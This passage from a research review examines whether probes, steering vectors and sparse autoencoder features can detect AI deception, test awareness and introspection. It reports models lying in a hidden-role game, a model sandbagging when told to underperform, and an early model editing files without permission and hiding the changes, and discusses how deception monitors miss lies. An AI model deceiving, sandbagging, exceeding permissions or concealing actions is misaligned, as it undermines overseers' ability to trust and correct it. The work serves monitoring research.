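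Safety-relevant behaviours score below comparable ordinary ones, and abstraction does not explain the gap. In Bas and Novak's study, misalignment scored almost 20 points lower than personality, and in the comparison above, the best scores for the three concepts close to safety were the lowest. Post-training could be responsible, since it trains models to avoid these behaviours. If so, prompting for these behaviours should also give lower scores. Prompting gave misalignment 69.4 and personality 87.9, nearly the same gap as under steering. The deficit therefore looks more like a general resistance to bad behaviour than a peculiarity of the steering vectors.

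Repeating the tests on base models could separate these explanations. If evil and sycophancy could be steered as well as humour and formality in the base models but less well in the chat versions, post-training would be the cause. If they were already harder to steer in the base models, the more likely cause would be how models represent these concepts or how judges score them.

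## What sparse autoencoder features show

A probe or steering vector may fail because of the examples used to define the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without such examples, and its features get their labels only afterwards. Whether a feature labelled "deception" works as a lie detector depends on how it got that label.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE has two layers. For each token, the first computes one number per feature, f = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the model's activation, w and b are that feature's weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild x. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large values of f, so most features are zero on any given token.

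Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the standard method for labelling features. A language model receives texts that activated the feature strongly, texts that activated it weakly, and random texts that did not activate it, and writes a short description of what activates the feature. A model then uses the description to guess how active the feature was on other texts, and the description's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true values.

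A feature's label has poor specificity if the feature is often active when the concept is absent, and poor sensitivity if the feature is often inactive when the concept is present. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had a model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four simple features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations matched the labels well. Sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because measuring it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature responds to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages.

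The most important property of a lie detector is its sensitivity, the share of lies it detects. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts about deception but inactive during all 1,000 lies that the model tells. Its label would still get a good score, because the labelling process doesn't use the lies.

### Writing about deception and deceiving

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to the model's pretraining data, without any chat transcripts. The texts that most strongly activated their feature for biding time and hiding strength included dialogue about waiting years for revenge. The texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" feature were about companies and prosecutors breaking promises. Both labels describe what a text is about, but a model that lies may write only "I am a Liberal", which isn't about deception.

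Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between concepts and attitudes such as beliefs and goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers also points out that a model can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even without having it. Deception could work the same way, because a model has to produce a false answer that serves some purpose, but it doesn't have to classify what it is doing as deception.

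Some features respond to an act as well as to descriptions of it. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for sarcastic praise is active on sarcastic comments themselves. The model's code error feature responds to division by zero and to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. The unsafe code feature responds both to discussions of security holes and to code that contains them.

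Sarcasm is usually recognizable from the text, and a bug is present in the code, so the SAE's training data contain many visible examples of both. A successful lie, however, looks just like a sincere statement. Labelled features could therefore do worse on deception than on sarcasm or bugs, even if the model represents all three equally well.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features influence behaviour by fixing a feature's value at a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it. The table shows some results from *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

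| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3 | reported an error in correct code |
| Unsafe code | 5 | wrote code with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | called the user a genius for "inventing" an old saying |
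| Secrecy | 5 | planned to lie to the user in its scratchpad |
| Scam emails | 10 | wrote a scam email instead of refusing |

Safety-relevant and ordinary features behaved much alike in these demonstrations. But the demonstrations are individual examples at different steering strengths, without success rates, so they can't show which kind of feature steers more reliably.

Feature values several times higher than any seen in the data also reveal little about what happens when Claude lies of its own accord, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against reading much into the existence of deception and power-seeking features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots should have such features. They want to know when the features become active.

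When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it said it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. They found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. Raising that feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This is only one prompt, and Claude may have been playing along. But a search of the feature dictionary for "deception" would not have found the conflict feature, and Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted its role either.

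### Silent features in a game of lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked labelled deception features while models were lying. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. A made-up transcript places the model in round six as the hidden Fascist leader, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model will probably lose the game if it tells the truth. Each of the 38 models was given between 2 and 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once. Models also lied when the teams had neutral names such as snails and slugs.

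The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. Four features were inactive during most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The last two inactive features are labeled for settings that have little to do with a board game, so their inactivity is not very surprising. The secrecy feature may have been responding to the game, which involves many hidden roles, rather than to the lie. Giving the model the Liberal role would test this, because the claim "I am a Liberal" would then be true.

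DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception. Turning these features up or down did not stop the model from lying, but turning down features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. They conclude that labelled features fail to detect or control strategic deception.

The steering result is weaker than it seems. If the deception features were already inactive in Llama, as they were in Gemma, turning them down would change nothing. Turning them up could not reveal much, because the model was already lying. The banana comparison is also uneven, since it tests whether the model mentions a subject, while the deception test concerns a behavior. Rhyming would be a better ordinary control. If turning down every feature labelled "rhyme" did not stop the model from writing rhyming couplets, the problem would not be specific to deception.

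### Missing information or missing labels

Even when a deception feature is inactive during a lie, the model's activations may still contain information about the lie, because the dictionary may have no feature for it. Chalmers notes that only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, though the model almost certainly has information about the others. The SAEs for that model also accounted for as little as 65 percent of the variance in its activations.

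The information may also be spread across many features, much as refusal seems to combine a shared core of features with others for particular topics. Suppose a lie raises each of 100 independent, normally distributed features by a fifth of a standard deviation. Each feature alone would detect lies with an AUROC of only 0.56, so a researcher checking them one at a time would see almost no signal, but their sum would reach 0.92.

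In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared SAE features for replies that made a trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters, which the researchers see as a sign that unlabelled features carry useful information. But making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns", which describe placing an order. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would also differ by chance.

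Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a better test in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-27B with 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench. The probes used either the dense activations or all 131,072 SAE features, so the results did not depend on how the features were labelled. To estimate how much information was available, they also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes used the activation after the model had been asked whether its last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression.

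| Kind of lie | Trained elsewhere: dense | SAE | Trained on the same set: dense | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

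The probes trained elsewhere performed so badly that comparing them reveals little about SAEs. The last two columns are more useful. The SAE features came within 0.03 of the dense activations on every set, so nearly all the linearly readable information about lying survived the conversion into features. An SAE can therefore preserve this information even if no feature's label would help anyone find it.

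Moustafa and colleagues' scores hardly support their description of the two sets involving hazardous topics as the main exception, where SAE features helped some probes. Across seven methods, the largest gain in AUROC on the multiple-choice set was 0.01, and on the other set AUROC fell for every method. Two methods did catch more lies on that second set, with the share rising from 20 to 36 percent for one and from 32 to 38 percent for the other, but since their AUROC fell, they were probably flagging more honest replies too.

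### Harmful words and harmful intent

Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, so they designed their data to distinguish intending harm from mentioning it. Some of their harmless examples contained the full text of a harmful request but asked only how many words it had, or told the model to ignore it. A detector that responded to dangerous subject matter would misclassify these. The final test used new data that included different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals, and unfamiliar jailbreaks.

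A linear probe on the dense activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new data. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples from the same sources, but did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed about half the gap.

The SAE itself lost some of the information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, the AUROC dropped by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. They had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than a dense probe, not worse. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, or that the SAE's dictionary may lack some of the concepts needed to represent it.

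The dense probe did far better than Wang and colleagues' harm probes, probably because Smith and colleagues used SAE features to remove formatting differences from their data and included alarming words in harmless requests. They did not repeat the comparison with an ordinary concept.

### AxBench and the reply to it

The main evidence on ordinary concepts comes from *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. The test sets included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a judge gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the benchmark combined them. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

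| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The third row is the closest ordinary counterpart to the silent deception features. The concepts came from the SAE's own labels, but the features with those labels detected them poorly. Using labelled examples to choose the features instead closed 90 percent of the gap between the SAE and the difference of means. So the SAE usually had a feature suitable for detection, but the labels led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The improvement is slightly less meaningful than it appears,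 because counting words worked almost as well.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply from May 2026, also mainly improved the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled Gemma Scope features with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched each feature with the tag it predicted best. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, filtered out features with little effect on the model's output, and took the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark), though prompting still did better.

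Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, because they did not expect every feature to need the same one. They write that the original benchmark, AxBench, used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength separately for every concept. The remaining difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per feature to choose and test the strength, compared with 10 in AxBench, which should make the choice more reliable.

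The concepts also became easier. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, probably because a popular topic such as baseball is easier to work into a reply than many of the original concepts. Easier concepts can't explain all of steering's improvement, because steering also closed most of its gap with prompting on how well replies expressed the concept. But keeping the best 50 matches selects topics for which the SAE has a good feature, while AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. The paper also reuses the original benchmark's difference-of-means scores instead of rerunning that method on the new topics. It shows that some SAE features steer well and that automatic labels had hidden this, but not that SAEs beat simple baselines on the same concepts.

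Neither study focuses on safety-relevant behaviour. Applying the Stack Exchange method to deception would also only identify features that respond to posts about lying, because a tag records what a post is about. To find a feature that responds to lying itself, researchers would need texts labelled by whether the writer was lying.

### A general weakness that affects deception more

SAEs perform poorly on ordinary concepts as well as safety-relevant ones. Dense methods beat them both on harmful intent and on AxBench's concepts, which are mostly ordinary. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAE features across 113 classification tasks, also mostly ordinary. Automatic labels are unreliable for ordinary concepts too. A "deception" feature that does not activate when a model deceives is therefore poor evidence that models represent deception differently from ordinary concepts.

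Labels may still cause more trouble for deception than for most ordinary concepts. Any text about baseball is a valid example of the concept, so researchers can find a better baseball feature by using enough labelled texts. To label an example of deception, they have to know what the model believed and why it answered as it did. Flattery and sarcasm, which are ordinary or nearly ordinary kinds of conduct, fall in between because they are usually recognizable from the text. If labelled features detected a model's own sarcasm but missed its lies, a likely explanation would be that lies are harder to recognize from the text. If they missed both, the problem would be with SAE labels for conduct in general.

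### Features in a safety audit

Developers already use SAE features to look for bad behaviour. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations during training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated system sampled training transcripts, flagged those where a feature's activation was in its top 1 percent, grouped similar cases and filtered them for worrying behaviour. The companion page *White-Box Interpretability* lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the feature labels.

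Some of these features were active while the model was doing something wrong, not just reading about it. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that an early version of the model found a way to edit files without permission and then hid the changes from the version history. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the model's reasoning in such cases. If the reasoning described the plan to hide the edits, the features may have been responding to that description. Comparing episodes with and without such a description would show whether the features also respond to concealment that the model doesn't describe.

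This kind of monitoring is a good way to find incidents that nobody thought to look for, and it doesn't need perfect labels because the flagged transcripts get a second check. But a cutoff at the top 1 percent flags some transcripts no matter how honest the model is, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often it deceives. The monitoring also misses lies that activate none of the chosen features.

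## Self-knowledge: what models represent about themselves

Models may represent facts about themselves as well as about the world. Researchers have studied whether a model can tell if it knows a fact, recognise its situation (for example, that it is taking a test), and report its own internal state. All three abilities matter for safety. For example, a model that cannot tell what it doesn't know will make things up, and a model that recognises tests could behave well only during tests.

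Unlike topic or syntax, facts about the model itself, such as whether it knows an answer or is being tested, don't have to be stated in the text. For example, the question "When was John Lofting born?" has the same subject and grammar for every model, but only some models know the answer. However, these facts usually correlate with ordinary properties that could be confounds. Models know more about famous people, tests tend to look like exams, and tampering with a model's activations makes them unusual.

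### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for sparse features that indicate whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, and ranked features by their lowest score across the four types.

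The feature that best detected known names responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the one that best detected unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and in one example the model also declined a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The sparse autoencoders used to find these features were trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed a representation that already existed.

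The steering vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation, so a second experiment, which added no vector, is more convincing. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits these two features alongside 147 features for subject-verb agreement, a rare comparison with an ordinary concept. But the grammatical features come from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, so a difference between the two sets could be due to the model rather than the concept.

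### Familiarity and knowledge

These features could also be responding to how often the model has seen a name. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature, although a reader who knows of Michael Jordan would recognise him.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of wrong answer in Llama-3-8B. They stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an associated error, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training data. A guess about the birthplace of an unknown woman is an example of an unassociated error. The table shows how the model's answers divided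 between these groups, with Wikipedia page views as the measure of fame.

| Fame of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Their sorting partly guarantees this result, because they classed errors as associated when the model used the subject's name as it does in correct answers. But corrupting the activations directly also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, which the sorting did not guarantee. Among the most famous subjects, 14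 of every 48 errors were associated, so a detector that relies on recall would miss many of the mistakes users are likely to encounter.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with four Polish models. The study compared well-known names with both obscure real names and invented ones. A measure of how widely the activations were spread separated the well-known names from the obscure real ones with scores of 0.96 to 1.00, so the strangeness of invented names cannot explain the signal. The measure did not predict whether the models' answers were correct. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning worked better, with scores of up to 0.87.

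Researchers could separate self-knowledge from fame by using two models that answer different questions correctly, such as one trained mostly on Polish text and one trained mostly on English. They would train two probes on the Polish model's activations, one to predict which questions that model answers correctly and the other to predict which questions the English model answers correctly. If both probes worked equally well, the activations would reflect general fame. If the first worked better, that would be evidence that the activations reflect something more specific.

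Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors when the model does answer. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model distinguished wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732, so it responds to some extent to the model's own ignorance. It also responds to news text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The deception features in the game of lies mostly did not respond to the model's own deception, but DeLeeuw and colleagues chose those features by name, while Ferrando and colleagues used labelled errors to find theirs.

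### Questions without an answer

A model may also have to recognise that a question has no answer. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to detect this in Gemma 2, using questions paired with passages that did or did not answer them. On new examples from the same source, linear probes were about 90 percent accurate and the best single sparse autoencoder features were about 80 percent accurate.

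Results varied across the other datasets. Both methods did well on simple equations, which were unanswerable if they contained a variable with no assigned value, but much worse on a set of yes-or-no questions. On questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, the linear probe did badly, while a few of the sparse features did considerably better. Combining features improved accuracy on the original passages but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Some features worked well on several of those datasets, but training on the original passages did not identify them.

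Most of these tests do not require self-knowledge. A reader can tell from the text alone that "n × t" has no value if t is never defined, or whether a passage contains an answer. Only the celebrity questions depend on what the model itself knows, and the fame of the name is again a confound there. If the linear probe had learned to compare a question with a passage, it would be expected to fail on these questions, as it did. Heindrich and colleagues did not test an ordinary concept across equally varied datasets. A more direct test of self-knowledge would drop the passage, label each question by whether the model answers it correctly, and measure whether the probe still works.

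### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell testing from real use (deployment). In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes for it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with six sets of contrasting examples. They tested the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as typical of testing or deployment. The best probe from each set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829.

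A probe trained on SAD itself scored highest. A probe trained on simple contrasts instead reached 0.816, compared with 0.598 for counting special characters, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction. These baselines rule out special characters and prompt length as explanations, but not exam format as a whole. The probe also gave test-like scores to benchmark-style mathematics questions from real users.

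Nguyen and colleagues then tried to counter sandbagging by steering. Llama answered 58.6 percent of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects correctly, but only 15.6 percent when told to underperform. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 percent of this gap. Steering with sparse features recovered up to 25 percent of the gap, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 percent. Guessing randomly among the four options would score 25 percent, which would recover about 22 percent of the gap. Even the best features may therefore have done little more than stop the model from avoiding the right answer.

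Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose using four groups of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often two probes classified each group as a test. The first probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which is the usual method, and the second was trained on all four groups.

| Prompts | Usual training | All four groups |
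|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual training produced a probe that detected the layout of the requests rather than formal language, since rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect.

Devbunova takes the second column as a sign that the probe learned the real concept once format no longer revealed the label. But the probe could instead have learned to recognise the four sources. The opening line of a test conversation contains little to suggest a test on its own, so a probe that labels every such line as a test has probably learned that dataset's style. Testing the probe on benchmarks and chats from new sources would show which it learned.

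*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that format also accounts for much of models' ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as one or the other. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four groups, the best score was only 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

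Nayan and colleagues report higher scores for probes, but their two main figures come from different tests. Difference-of-means probes reached at most 0.86 on SAD prompts, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Logistic regression probes trained on the original SAD prompts scored at least 0.98 on reworded versions of new prompts. The rewording lowered Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent but hardly affected the probe.

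They conclude that the model's internal representation of being tested does not depend on format. However, the rewording kept each prompt's meaning, so a probe that had learned which subjects tend to come up in tests would also have worked on the reworded prompts. Running the same probe on Devbunova's four groups would be a harder test.

Their steering results are also difficult to interpret. Adding the evaluation direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the rate by the same amount. Random vectors had no such effect. Yet when the researchers told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points. If the direction represented being tested, adding it should also have reduced compliance.

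### What models represent and what they mention

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the format problem in their training data. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used this direction to separate real chats from prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, but at some other layers it fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models.

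This is better evidence of a general representation, because the direction came from an explicit statement and still separated the two datasets, whose prompts contain no such statement. But real chats differ from MASK prompts in many ways, and the only control was a random direction. A stronger control would be a direction built from pairs such as "You are talking to a doctor" and "You are talking to a teacher". If that direction also separated the datasets, the result would have little to do with testing.

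The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to MASK prompts. The probe's score for how test-like a prompt was also barely predicted whether the reply mentioned a test, with rank correlations below 0.19.

These correlations are low partly because so few replies mentioned a test. If a share p of replies mention one, even a probe that ranks all of them above the rest can reach a rank correlation of at most about √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.41 for the larger Olmo model, where 6.1 percent of replies scored above zero, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where 0.17 percent did. The Olmo correlation is still well below its limit, but the Nemotron result is nearly uninformative. All the prompts also came from a test, so the comparison could not show whether the probe distinguishes test prompts from others.

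Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo models through post-training. The base models already separated tests from chats. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, improved the separation and rotated the direction that distinguishes the two. The new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Later stages barely changed it. The larger model mentioned testing in 0.9 percent of replies in its base version and 6.1 percent in its final reasoning version. The researchers did not follow an ordinary direction through the same stages, so fine-tuning may rotate directions for tense or sentiment just as much.

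Exam format is also evidence of a test, so a model isn't wrong to use it. But a representation of being tested should respond to other clues, such as an implausible scenario or a mention of grading, and should not respond when a student pastes in homework. The best control would be to train a probe on one type of clue and test it on the others.

### Reporting injected concepts

Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to infer from your behaviour. A model can make a correct statement about itself without this kind of access. One model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But later work found that such reports follow the style of the text the model has just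 written, a clue that any reader could also use.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for privileged access by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Lindsey computed a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey started adding the vector just before this question and kept adding it from then on. To succeed, the model had to first say that it noticed something, without yet mentioning the word, and then name the concept correctly.

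Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, the production versions of Claude made no false reports in 100 trials. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so the vectors did not simply make the model agree.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to rely on the model first reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to say a particular word. The experiments did not directly show that the reports met this last condition.

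*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, detection peaked at 53.9 percent for Qwen3-235B and 31.7 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, but neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 percent were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

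The control results were less clean than Claude's. At one of the settings where Qwen did best, injection also led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands 29 percent of the time. It said "yes" 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the effect. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false reports without an injection, but they ran only 30 such trials on Qwen, so the actual rate could be almost 10 percent.

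### How detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces Gemma-3-27B's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. The first group responds to many kinds of injected vectors and suppresses the second, which normally makes the model answer "no". This behaviour depends on post-training. The base model's output indicated an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In a model with public checkpoints, reliable detection appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

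Detection also uses more than one direction. If a model detected a vector v only when w·v exceeded some positive threshold, for a single fixed direction w, it could never detect both v and −v, because w·v and w·(−v) cannot both be positive. Yet for 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between their vectors and the negative of that difference. The study did not look for the same pattern in an ordinary judgement, such as whether a sentence is formal.

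Refusal interferes with these reports, possibly because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Ablating the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but it also raised false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model's role mattered too. Asking for a story about an AI reporting its state produced false reports, much as a conversation can shift a model's answers about its own consciousness.

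### Noticing tampering or noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

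Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. One set of labels came from a probe for whether an action was ethical. When they randomised the probe's training labels, the model could barely predict the probe's output, even though that output still depended on the activations. The model had probably been judging the ethics of the text. They point out that sentiment analysis also uses a model's activations but is not considered introspection.

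Information about an injected vector can be present even in an untrained model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to Olmo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. The table compares the model's answers with those of a linear probe on its activations. Random guessing would score 11.1 percent.

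| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe beats chance before any training, whereas Bao and colleagues' truth probes fell to roughly chance when they randomised the weights. The architecture alone carries traces of the injection to later tokens, so detecting those traces does not show self-knowledge. The trained model learns to report the location, but Rubin and colleagues caution that it may only be reading an easily accessible trace. Its accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when they injected the vector a few layers later.

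*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It keeps the text fixed, varies the position of the injection, and describes a process in which the model handles information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before answering. This is more than a reflex, but a detector of general oddness could work in the same way. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation is unusually long. The rule would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but it would not represent that state as the model's own.

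A better test would change one internal signal while holding fixed everything that normally varies with it, including how unusual the activations are overall. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) applies this idea to training and finds that training models on such interventions makes them rely less on correlated signals when they report on themselves.

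Most of the injected concepts were ordinary words, so these experiments reveal little about whether a model could report its own deception. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, which included both "betrayal" and "tradition". Injecting safety-relevant and ordinary concepts at equal strength would show whether models report the safety-relevant ones less readily. Repeating the test after ablating refusal would show whether post-training is the reason.

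## What the differences mean for monitoring

A developer who cannot rely on a model to report its own deception needs another way to detect it. Probes are one option, and they need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. But a deception probe could fail where a topic probe succeeds, even if the model represented both concepts equally cleanly, because deception is probably much rarer in ordinary use and is much harder to label.

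### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company runs a deception detector on one million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The detector catches 95 percent of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9 percent.

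If the same detector looked for an ordinary concept that occurs in 5 percent of conversations, such as cooking, it would raise 47,500 correct alarms and 9,500 false ones, a precision of about 83 percent. This difference in precision could arise even if the model represented cooking and deception in the same way. An ordinary topic as rare as deception would also give a precision of 0.9 percent. AUROC does not depend on how common a concept is, so it cannot reveal low precision caused by rarity.

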